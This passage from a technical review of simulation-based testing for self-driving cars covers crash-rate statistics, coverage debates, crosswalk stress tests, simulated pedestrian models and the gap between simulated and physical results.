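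As a check, the team measured the simulated human drivers' crash rate, which was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, very close to the real figure. The team had tuned the human errors to accident statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. It also concerns only human drivers, whereas Autoware may have trouble with ordinary behaviour that people handle without thinking. Accident records are a poor guide to whether the simulation reproduces that behaviour at the right frequency. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

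Another limit is that the program uses a model of human driving to predict which moves would be dangerous for the ego vehicle. A fault specific to Autoware may therefore appear no more often than it naturally would, like the second fault in the example above. Liu and colleagues keep some randomness in the choice of moves to reduce this risk.

An earlier paper, *TeraSim* (2025), reports 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware's planning module, which received ground truth instead of sensor data. It compares this with a human rate of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶, so Autoware's crash rate is about 2,200 times the human rate, compared with 1,000 times in the later estimate. More of the difference between these two ratios comes from the human figure than from the simulation.

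Despite these uncertainties, the estimate still shows that Autoware crashes far more often than people do. Even if it were ten times too high, the software would crash a hundred times as often. The uncertainties would matter a great deal for an agent with a crash rate close to the human one, because an error by a factor of two could change whether it seemed safer or more dangerous than a person.

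### When a test finds no failures

An agent that never fails in n runs has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the "rule of three":

p ≤ 3 / n, with 95 per cent confidence

If an agent has no failures in 3,000 runs, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, a tester would need a million simulated miles without a crash to show that an agent crashes no more often than the average Michigan driver. Rarer events require far more miles. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's safety would take over 11 billion miles, at a significance level of 95 per cent and a statistical power of 80 per cent.

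The bound applies only to the kinds of scenarios the tester sampled. If all 3,000 runs were in dry weather, it does not cover rain. If the tester drew pedestrians' speeds evenly between 1 and 3 metres per second, the bound holds for that range and that distribution of speeds.

The runs must also be independent. A simulator with a fixed seed repeats the same drive exactly, so 3,000 repetitions may amount to a single test. Slightly altered copies of a few situations, such as DoppelTest's 52 accidents, add little independent evidence.

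### Sifakis's coverage objection

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues that large numbers of simulated miles cannot establish safety without a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. In conventional software, testers can count the lines of code or the branches that a set of tests has run. There is no accepted equivalent for a car in traffic, so nobody can tell which dangerous situations a billion simulated miles have left out.

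Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial solution in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, dividing driving into a few basic situations and looking for the hardest case in each that a car could still handle. They tested merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. In each of the first three, the ego vehicle has to decide whether to wait or go when a car with right of way is approaching and another car is stationary beyond the point of conflict.

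At a yield sign, going is safe if the ego vehicle can clear the junction before the arriving car reaches it, and can then stop behind the stationary car. The smallest safe distance to the arriving car is

x = s · T

where s is the speed limit on the main road and T the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the junction. In the study, the limit was 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) and the junction 24 metres long. Going by the acceleration figures for Baidu's Apollo, a car starting from rest needs about 5.4 seconds, so the arriving car must be at least 120 metres away. The researchers tested distances around such critical values. Since a safe decision exists in each case, they argue, failures are the agent's responsibility.

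They ran 14,506 cases on four open agents: Apollo, Autoware and the drivers that come with CARLA and LGSVL. They found defects in 3,962 cases, or 27.31 per cent. The table gives the percentage of cases with a defect.

| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.8 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 31.5 |
| Changing lanes | 33.3 | 0 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4 | 38.8 | 47.5 | 58.1 |
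| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |

About a third of the defects (1,405) were collisions, and in 948 of these the arriving car drove into the ego vehicle. Most of the other defects were violations, such as stopping inside the junction, or software failures. Apollo had 667 software failures while changing lanes. Autoware had no defects in lane changes because it never changed lanes, so a zero in the table does not always mean good driving.

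The researchers deliberately chose critical distances and tested more finely where an agent switched from waiting to going, which is where most problems occurred, so the 27.31 per cent is not a crash rate. Random tests could miss these problems because a problem can be confined to a narrow range of distances. When Apollo had to merge from a standstill with plenty of room ahead, it waited safely if the arriving car was 85 metres away and merged safely if it was 95 metres away. At 90 metres, it hesitated, pulled out just as the other car arrived, and hit its side.

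Testing only the hardest cases saves a great deal of work if an agent that passes them also passes the easier ones. Li and colleagues call such an agent "rational". In a 2025 study they added four end-to-end agents, InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive, and found that five of the eight agents were not rational. All four end-to-end agents had safety failures in cases easier than ones they had passed, at rates of 1.7 to 7.3 per cent in one or two kinds of situation. Of the modular agents, only Apollo had such failures.

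Even simple braking was inconsistent in seven of the eight agents. When Apollo brakes from 20 metres per second, it needs 50 metres to stop, and it covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 metres per second. But when it starts braking at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore does not show that the car could start braking at any lower speed it passes through and stop in the distance that remains.

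In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 肖 (2026) asked Sifakis about companies that cite 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis rejected this as proof of safety. He said simulated miles mean something only if the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. Without a coverage criterion, he sees no scientific basis for calling a driverless taxi safe. Sifakis has advised the ride-hailing company CaoCao Mobility, which is developing such taxis, since June 2026. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same argument and concludes that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence, however many miles it covers.

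### The case for statistical and scenario-based testing

Defenders of statistical testing agree that raw mileage is a poor argument for safety, and Liu and colleagues call testing by mileage alone impractical even in simulation. To address the coverage problem, defenders propose sampling situations in proportion to how often they occur. A random sample of traffic does not need to include every situation, just as an opinion poll does not need to reach every voter. The rule of three holds even for failures that nobody has thought of, provided that the simulation can produce them at a realistic frequency.

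They also argue that even a complete list of difficult situations does not yield a crash rate, which the public needs to judge whether the benefits of autonomous vehicles outweigh the harm. According to a study they cite, over 90 per cent of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, tests that concentrate on extreme cases could miss the conditions in which most crashes happen.

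This is a good answer to the claim that safety evidence requires full coverage, but it is less convincing on whether the sample is realistic. Traffic situations have no equivalent of the voter register that a pollster can sample from, and the data are thinnest for the rare events that cause crashes. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Li and colleagues put the required reliability at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of driving without a failure. A simulator as fast as GIGAFLOW could produce that much driving in about five weeks, though without cameras or human drivers.

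Scenario-based testing tries to cover known situations systematically. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the approach to the PEGASUS project, which developed it because testing by distance was impractical, and notes that how to measure coverage remains an open question. Liu and colleagues supplement their crash estimate with scenarios that serve as a kind of driving test of 14 skills. They took the range of cut-ins from 11,701 recorded examples and addressed the objection about unavoidable crashes by excluding those that would require harder braking than any human driver had managed. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It crashed in 71 per cent of runs where an oncoming vehicle was in its lane, but in none where a car cut in.

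Liu and colleagues state a confidence level of 95 per cent for the cut-in result, which is based on 36 cases, each run three times. They assume that an agent that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. Without this assumption, 36 passes in 36 randomly chosen cases would show only, at that confidence level, that the agent fails in less than about 8 per cent of all such cases. The assumption is risky because an agent can fail a case even when it passes very similar ones, as Apollo did when it crashed at 90 metres but not at 85 or 95.

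Li and colleagues' method depends on a similar assumption, which most of the agents they tested violate. They conclude that developers should design agents to be testable, and in the 2024 study they favour using AI only for perception and conventional software for decisions. That would rule out end-to-end agents, including some with the highest benchmark scores. Until agents behave more consistently, a crash estimate is best used together with a set of critical cases, since the estimate can miss a narrow fault like Apollo's and the cases cannot show how often such a fault would cause a crash.

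## Simulated pedestrians and crosswalk tests

Crosswalks are a common test for driving agents because a few metres can decide the outcome, as in Apollo's merging test, and the pedestrian may stop, run or turn back after seeing the car. Parked vehicles also often block the view until late. The result depends heavily on how the tester makes the simulated pedestrian behave.

### Why timing decides the outcome

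Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), its agent reacts after 0.5 seconds, and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2b) = 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 metres

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the braking rate. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second and enters it after 2.1 seconds. In that time, the car would cover 30 metres at constant speed. If it is 30 metres away when the pedestrian sets off, it can stop about 9 metres short. A further delay of about 0.65 seconds uses up this margin.

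| Further delay (s) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops 9 m short |
| 0.5 | Stops 2 m short |
| 0.65 | Stops at the pedestrian's line |
| 0.8 | Reaches the line at 19 km/h |
| 1.0 | Reaches the line at 30 km/h |
| 1.5 | Reaches the line at 46 km/h |

A vision network that misses the pedestrian in several frames can delay braking, and so can slow computation. CARLA's synchronous mode does not count computation time, so an agent that needed an extra 0.7 seconds for its calculations would stop in time in the simulator but reach the pedestrian at 11 km/h on a real road.

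A blocked view has the same effect as a delay. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until they are one metre from the car's path, the car has 0.7 seconds and 10 metres left, and it cannot stop. A careful driver might have slowed down before passing the van, so a tester has to decide whether the agent should have too.

The pedestrian's response matters just as much. A pedestrian running at 3 metres per second clears a two-metre-wide path in 1.7 seconds, before the car arrives, even if it never brakes. If the pedestrian freezes halfway, they are still in the path when that car arrives.

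### Adaptive stress testing at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) looked for the most likely way a car could hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Earlier research had used adaptive stress testing on aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

They set up the search as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step decisions. At each step, a decision maker chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action. Here, the decision maker is the search program, which tries to cause a collision. For each pedestrian it chooses six numbers per step: the acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The reward is

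- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000·d if time runs out without a collision, where d is the final distance between car and pedestrian in metres;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an action is:

M = √(Σᵢ aᵢ² / σᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is one of the six numbers and σᵢ is its normal spread. A pedestrian who keeps a steady course and is observed without measurement error has an M of 0, which adds no penalty. An M of 1 adds a penalty of 0.7, and an M of 10 adds 2.4. The large penalty for running out of time makes the program find a collision first. The smaller penalties then push it towards a collision that needs as little unusual behaviour as possible.

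The car drove at 40 km/h in a simple traffic simulator rather than in CARLA. It followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers adapted the model to treat the nearest pedestrian on the road as that vehicle, and the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the pavement. The table compares two search methods, tree search and deep reinforcement learning. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

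| Starting position (distance from the centre of the car's lane) | Reward, tree search / deep learning | Simulator steps, tree search / deep learning | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | −131 / −62 | 491 million / 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | −38 / −1.7 | 1.85 million / 0.8 million | Car |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m on opposite sides | −161 / −52 | 1,610 million / 1 million | Pedestrian |

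In all three cases, deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and in two of them it needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps. Tree search received a lower reward partly because it could not reduce the measurement errors to exactly zero, and the small remaining errors added up.

The collision in the second row is the most useful to a developer. The pedestrian walked straight on from 4 metres away, and the car reacted too late because it ignored people on the pavement. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car take account of people beyond the kerb. In the other two cases, the pedestrian turned towards it, and the collision did not show how to improve the car's driving.

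"Most likely" here means most likely according to the pedestrian model, in which people on average hold their course whatever the car does. Real pedestrians usually look, and many would stop, so a collision that this search ranks as very likely could be rare on a real road. Koren and colleagues say a better model might account for the car's position and the pedestrian's attention, among other influences.

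### Steering the search towards the car's own mistakes

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, showed how serious the problem of blame is. In their test, two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A failure occurred when the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures that the original method returned, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

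The researchers tried two changes to the reward. One gave the program extra reward for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. With the same amount of searching, the results became more varied.

| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

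The other change counted a collision only if the car had behaved improperly beforehand. The standard was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye that defines minimum safe distances and the proper response when a road user gets closer than those distances. In a simpler test with one car and one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car had followed the rules. With the new reward, the car broke them in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, measurement errors kept the car from braking for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

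RSS sets a low standard with the values used in this study. The researchers assumed no reaction time and strong braking, so a car travelling at 40 km/h does not have to slow down until it is about 9 metres from a stationary obstacle. A car can therefore drive briskly past people waiting at the kerb without violating RSS, although many drivers would consider this careless.

### A slower pedestrian outside the car's view

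Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues used CARLA in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) to search for a crossing at which the simulator's own emergency braking system would fail. Their program set five parameters at the start of each run and could not change them afterwards, whereas adaptive stress testing steers the pedestrian at every step. The values listed for the five parameters allow 100,000 combinations (10 × 10 × 25 × 4 × 10).

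A neural network generated the combinations and learned from a reward of 0.25 points for each collision. Two smaller terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01, favored runs in which the car spent more time within the RSS safe distance or ended closer to the pedestrian. The program ran 4,000 simulations, and after about 2,000 the network was generating nearly the same dangerous crossing each time. The table compares that crossing with a harmless one.

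| Parameter | Values searched | Collision | Car stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the car's starting position | 1 to 10 m | 9 m | 7 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | around 1.46 m/s | 1.24 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
| Pedestrian's acceleration | 0 to 0.1 m/s² | 0.007 m/s² | 0.076 m/s² |
| Shift in the pedestrian's starting position | 3 to 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Weather | 10 presets | Preset 8 | Preset 8 |

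The car hit the slower pedestrian, which Karunakaran and colleagues attribute to the system's narrow field of view. The faster pedestrian reached the middle of the road well before the car arrived, so the system detected them and stopped the car with about six metres to spare. The slower one stayed outside the detection area until it was too late to avoid a collision.

A speed of 1.24 metres per second is ordinary for a pedestrian, so this failure can occur without unusual behaviour. A tester who assumed that faster pedestrians are always more dangerous would have missed it. The explanation is plausible, but the car's starting position and the pedestrian's acceleration also differ between the two runs. Repeating the collision with only the walking speed changed would show whether speed was the cause. The search ended with one type of failure, but because it starts at random, a second search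 may end with another.

### How CARLA's own pedestrians move

In these searches, a program controls the pedestrian, but many other studies fill the streets with CARLA's default pedestrians, whose controller (the "AI walker") plans a route to a destination and avoids obstacles. Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2026) report in *ARCANE-PedSynth* that only 9 per cent of these pedestrians cross the road. They attribute this to CARLA's navigation mesh, the map of walkable surfaces, which treats the road as an obstacle and so keeps pedestrians on the pavement.

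A low crossing rate can be realistic. In JAAD and PIE, two well-known collections of dashboard video, fewer than 10 per cent of frames show someone crossing, although a share of frames is not directly comparable with a crossing rate. But when few pedestrians cross, an agent can drive a long way without having to give way, so a low number of pedestrian collisions may reflect how rarely anyone stepped out.

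Riaz and colleagues raised the rate to between 40 and 75 per cent, depending on the settings. Their software leaves a pedestrian under CARLA's control on the pavement, then switches the controller off and sends direction and speed commands directly. Four measures raise the number of crossings:

1. The program places 90 per cent of potential crossers on the pavement 10 to 55 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.
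2. It gives 75 per cent of pedestrians a crossing behaviour. Half of these cross normally, a quarter suddenly, and a quarter away from a crosswalk.
3. It places some pedestrians directly in the driving lanes.
4. It forms groups of two or three people who cross together, with a probability of 40 per cent.

Each pedestrian has one of 12 states, such as checking traffic, hesitating, pausing in mid-road or retreating, and one of five characters, from a hurried business person to a cautious elderly one. The decision to cross follows a gap-acceptance rule, which compares the time until the next vehicle arrives with the time the pedestrian needs:

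TTC > τ + Δ + w / s

TTC is the shortest time to collision with any vehicle in range. The threshold τ is 3 to 6 seconds, depending on the character, and Δ is a safety buffer of 0.5 to 1 second. The width of the road is w, and the walking speed is s. On a road 7 metres wide, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 5 seconds to cross. Even the boldest character, with a 3-second threshold and a 0.5-second buffer, would wait for a gap of 8.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 118 metres in that time.

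The pedestrians are less careful around the ego vehicle. Those the program selects to cross commit to crossing when the vehicle is 10 to 40 metres away, which is at most 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h. This produces the close encounters the researchers wanted, but a car at that speed needs 21 metres to stop, so it could not avoid hitting some of these pedestrians by braking alone. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres and could stop for all of them.

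The software is mainly meant to produce training data for networks that predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road. The researchers used it to make 533 video clips with 3,426 pedestrians, 62.5 per cent of whom cross. A prediction network trained on clips from two CARLA towns was right 85 per cent of the time in another town. Riaz and colleagues point out that this does not show how well such a network would work on real video.

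### Real human movement

In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) replace the standard walking animation with recordings of human movement. They began with about 30,000 movements from motion-capture laboratories and videos, selected those whose descriptions mentioned walking or similar movement, checked them by eye, and kept 4,730. Converting these for CARLA took several steps because the simulator's skeleton has different joints and an unusual resting posture.

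The benchmark has 110 routes with 30 vehicles and 30 pedestrians each. Twenty of the pedestrians on each route stand at the roadside gesturing or looking around, and when the ego vehicle approaches, they cross, start to cross, or stay where they are. Ramesh and colleagues tested InterFuser, TransFuser and BEVDriver, which had collision rates at or near zero on the CARLA Leaderboard. On the new routes, their collision rates rose to as much as 7.43 per kilometre. The risk of a serious injury (level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale) reached 12.94 per cent.

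False-positive braking, in which an agent brakes unnecessarily, reached 33 per cent of cases. This measure matters because an agent could avoid every pedestrian collision by stopping whenever someone stands near the kerb, and a test in which every pedestrian crosses would reward that behaviour.

The pedestrians' movements were recorded from real people, but mostly during everyday activities with no car present, so their reactions to traffic are not realistic. The software reroutes a pedestrian who is about to walk into a wall or a parked vehicle, but is designed to allow collisions with moving vehicles. The agents may therefore have been unable to avoid some of the collisions, and a real person who saw the car coming might have prevented others. The results are good evidence that the agents had adapted to CARLA's simpler pedestrians, but not of how often the agents would hit people on a real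 street.

### Pedestrians that learn to cross

A different approach is to train the pedestrian to respond to traffic. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated pedestrian some human limitations and let it learn by trial and error in CARLA. It perceives at most the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and estimates their distance with some error. It makes a decision every 0.3 seconds and needs about 0.35 seconds to change its movement. It can stand, walk at 1.2 metres per second, run at 3, or step back at 2.

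The simulated pedestrian earned 40 points for reaching the other side and lost 120 for being in a collision. It lost smaller amounts for time taken, for running or stepping back, and for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. The surrounding cars stopped for traffic lights and queues but did not give way to pedestrians.

The researchers compared the trained model with ten findings from studies of real pedestrians. Three concern gap acceptance. People accept a gap more readily if the car will take longer to arrive, and after a long wait they accept gaps they had refused before. For the same arrival time, they cross more often in front of a faster car. A car 4 seconds away is 56 metres off at 50 km/h but 33 metres off at 30 km/h, and the greater distance apparently makes the gap look safer than it is. The model reproduced all three tendencies.

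The model also reproduced two findings about yielding. Pedestrians step out earlier if a braking car approaches slowly, and earlier if it stops 8 metres before the crosswalk instead of 4. In dense traffic, the simulated pedestrians more often hesitated, turned back, or crossed one lane at a time. Running increased only slightly, and the evidence for that trend is weak.

The model's results match the human results in direction but not in exact numbers. The model stepped out at different times from the human participants, partly because the starting positions and vehicle movements were different. Wang and colleagues also chose the rewards, so some of the resemblance may reflect their choices. For instance, the penalty for lost time encourages the impatience they later found.

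They then tested CARLA's default walker on the same crosswalks, using a script to give it a destination on the other side. According to their comparison, the walker can hesitate and abandon a crossing, but it does not respond to a vehicle's arrival time and speed as people do. A vehicle hit it in 23.3 per cent of 2,000 runs. The trained model had collisions in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, crossed successfully in 82.3 per cent, and stayed on its side until time ran out in the rest. On an unfamiliar map, its collision rate rose to 9.5 per cent, and further training there reduced it to 8.2 per cent.

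A collision rate of 7.5 per cent is still far higher than that of real pedestrians. Someone who crossed a road twice a day at that rate would be hit about once a week. The model behaves more like a human than the default walker does, but it isn't yet realistic enough to estimate how often a driving agent would hit people with. The experiments also used only CARLA's ordinary traffic, not a driving agent under test.

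In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, one for the driver and one for the pedestrian, on 336 real near misses from drone videos of urban intersections. Each near miss had a time to collision below 5 seconds. They refined both networks in CARLA, where the networks took over from the standard controls whenever the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. The resulting dataset contains 198,157 encounters between a pedestrian and a car turning right.

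The generated paths differed from real ones by an average of 7 centimetres, and people who compared the two could not tell them apart. Pedestrians gave way more often when the car was closer or faster, as they do in reality. These pedestrians learned from real conflicts, so there is stronger evidence that their evasive movements are realistic than there is for the trained model by Wang and colleagues. But these pedestrians cover only right turns, and the driver network learned to help avoid the collision, which a driving agent under test may not do.

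Pu and colleagues programmed pedestrians to keep heading for the other side, and they discarded encounters in which the pedestrian ended up no more than 4 metres from the starting point. This excludes pedestrians who waited at the kerb throughout or turned back after a step or two, so the dataset cannot show how often pedestrians do either.

### The same crosswalk in reality and in virtual reality

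Researchers can have a person play the pedestrian in virtual reality (VR), with no risk of being hit by a car, instead of modelling the pedestrian. The results are useful only if people behave in VR as they do on the street. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, with 18 people at a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and at a copy of it in CARLA.

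In both settings, a self-driving car approached at 30 km/h and stopped before the crosswalk, braking either gently (0.9 m/s²) or harder (1.8 m/s²). In half the trials, a light on its front changed from red to green to show that it would give way. Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round when the car was about 40 metres away, and crossed when they chose to. The real car had a backup driver and a supervisor with an emergency stop.

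People were more cautious in VR. They felt less safe, walked more slowly and spent more time looking at the car. When the light was off, they also waited longer and stepped out with the car closer to them. Because the car was braking, waiting gave them more evidence that it would stop, whereas a smaller gap would be a risk with a car at constant speed. Under gentle braking, the car had slowed to about 15 km/h 10 metres before its stopping point.

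With the light on, there was no clear difference in when people crossed. People relied more on the light in VR and more on how the car braked on the real street. One likely reason is that the light was easier to notice in the headset. A manufacturer that tested such a light only in VR could therefore overestimate its benefit.

Eighteen participants are enough to detect large differences but not to describe how groups such as older people differ. Most had little or no experience of VR, and the headset ran at only 15 to 20 frames per second, which may have added to their caution. The experiment used one car, in sunshine, and the car stopped in every trial that counted. If the same caution appears in other VR experiments, a pedestrian model based on their data would wait too long, and agents tested against it would look safer than they are.

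### What a pass or a failure means

A pedestrian who walks straight out without looking is a fair test of braking. Children and distracted adults do this, and so do test-track dummies. If the agent had a clear view and enough distance to stop but still hits the pedestrian, the agent is at fault, even if the pedestrian model is simple. Testers can use the stopping-distance formula as a first check. For a car at 50 km/h, hitting someone who stepped out 30 metres ahead points to a fault. If the distance was 10 metres, the tester has to ask whether the agent should have slowed down earlier.

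A pass shows much less, because an agent can rely on the pedestrian to keep walking. In the example at the start, the pedestrian leaves a two-metre-wide path after 3.6 seconds. An agent that predicts this could succeed every time by slowing just enough to arrive after 4 seconds and pass behind the pedestrian. If the pedestrian hesitated for one second in front of the car, the path would not be clear until 4.6 seconds, and the agent would have to notice and brake again. A pedestrian who turned back would be even harder to handle, because they would re-enter space the agent had counted as free.

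None of these pedestrian models includes eye contact. Riaz et al. and Wang et al. both list gaze among their models' omissions. People at a real crosswalk may try to catch a driver's eye before stepping out, but a driverless car has no driver to look back. The pedestrian and the car might then wait for each other, or the pedestrian might think the car is yielding when it is slowing for another reason. Passing a CARLA test with these models is not evidence that a car can handle either situation.

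More responsive pedestrians can make a test easier for the car to pass. Under the same traffic conditions, the collision rate fell from 23.3 to 7.5 per cent when the trained model replaced CARLA's default walker. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way can hide a car's failure to yield, and one who never reacts can make the car look worse than it would on the street. A tester can distinguish these effects by running the same crossing with both kinds of pedestrian. With the responsive pedestrian, the number of times it had to run or step back is more informative than the number of collisions, because it includes cases in which only the pedestrian prevented a collision.

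## Comparisons between simulated and physical tests

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the physical world. The most direct way to measure it is to run the same test in both. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways the gap can mislead a tester. False confidence, the more serious error for safety, arises when the simulator is easier than reality and hides failures. For example, an agent that stops for a simulated pedestrian may still hit a real one. False alarms are failures that happen only in the simulator, and engineers waste time on them.

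The gap has four main parts:

- **Sensors:** simulated camera images or distance measurements differ from what physical sensors would record.
- **Vehicle motion:** the simulated car brakes, turns or skids differently from the physical one.
- **Other road users:** simulated drivers and pedestrians move or react differently from people.
- **Scenario choice:** the tests contain different situations from those on the road, or the same situations in different proportions.

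Scenario choice would remain a problem even if a simulator reproduced everything else perfectly. The survey *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* by Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) lists lighting and surface textures among the visual causes of differences between simulated and physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues also consider how the car estimates its own position and which computer runs the driving software.

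The review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. About three quarters try to reduce the gap, but only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. A study that shows only that its images have become more realistic does not establish whether the car would drive differently.

### Other road users and scenario choice: one detector in two simulators

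Results can differ between simulators as well as between simulation and reality. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake, in two commercial automotive simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every test, a car drove along a straight road and a pedestrian crossed from the right. The researchers left out buildings and shadows to make the two versions of the scene as similar as possible.

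A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position to produce 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had failed to detect them. The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Where the search ran | Violations there | Still violations in the other simulator | New violations in the other simulator | Same verdict in both |
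|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34%) | 38 | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 376 of 400 (94%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, they still came close but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The 38 new violations also came from changes in detection, because PeVi had detected those pedestrians in PreScan. Among the PreScan scenarios, differences in movement therefore changed the verdict 106 times and differences in detection 83 times. In the opposite direction, from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, all 24 changes came from movement. Borg and colleagues attribute the differences in movement to how the simulators model cars and pedestrians, but their experiment does not separate the two. The HABIT benchmark shows the effect of pedestrian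 movement more clearly, since driving agents had far more collisions there once the pedestrians moved like recorded people.

The last column of the table shows the effect of scenario choice. The verdicts agreed in 94 per cent of one set of scenarios but only 53 per cent of the other, although the simulators and the warning system were the same in both rows. An agreement rate between two simulators therefore means little without an account of how the researchers chose the tests. Automated searches make disagreement more likely because they favour scenarios in which a small change in timing makes the difference between a near miss and a safe pass.

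The conditions under which PeVi failed also differed between the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations involved a fast car, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed mattered more. The only pattern common to both simulators was that PeVi missed the pedestrian whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or more. An engineer who used only one simulator could have spent time on a weakness that the other did not show.

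### Combining simulators

If simulators disagree, a tester could use several and trust only the failures they share. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such simulators "digital siblings". They used BeamNG and Udacity, which have different physics engines, to test three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. A search program generated 10,260 roads, and a test failed if the car left its lane.

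For each type of road, the researchers multiplied the failure probabilities from the two simulators. If a car fails on 80 per cent of sharp bends in one and 50 per cent in the other, the combined figure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. They then compared the combined figures with results from a third simulator, the digital twin of a small physical car. (A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular vehicle and place, built for comparison with the original.)

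With ordinary simulated images, the combined figures correlated with the twin's at 0.57 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The single simulators ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. With images altered to look like photographs, the range was 0.42 to 0.46 for the pair and 0.34 to 0.52 for single simulators. The pair did better than either simulator alone in four of the six comparisons and worse than both in one, so its main benefit is to protect testers against choosing the worse simulator by chance.

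Multiplying the two simulators' figures reduces false alarms but increases false confidence. If the car never fails in one simulator, the combined figure is zero, however often it fails in the other. Biagiola and colleagues chose this rule because physical tests are expensive and they wanted to pass only the most likely failures on to physical testing. A tester who most wants to avoid missing a danger should instead follow up any failure in either simulator.

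The study is also limited because it tries to predict results from another simulation rather than from physical tests. The researchers justify this with earlier evidence that the steering angles of the small car and its twin match, but that evidence also shows that their positions on the road differ.

### Sensors: a small car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy of both. The researchers matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the physical camera. Three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each drove 50 laps in both settings. The researchers trained each network twice, once on images from the simulator and once on images from the physical track.

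In undisturbed driving, steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical cars, but the cars' positions on the track did. The physical car drove less smoothly and made more corrections, and the networks were less certain of their predictions on it. The researchers suggest noisier images and mechanical delays as causes. If they had compared only steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulation was accurate. Small errors and delays add up in a closed loop, so similar steering commands can produce a different path.

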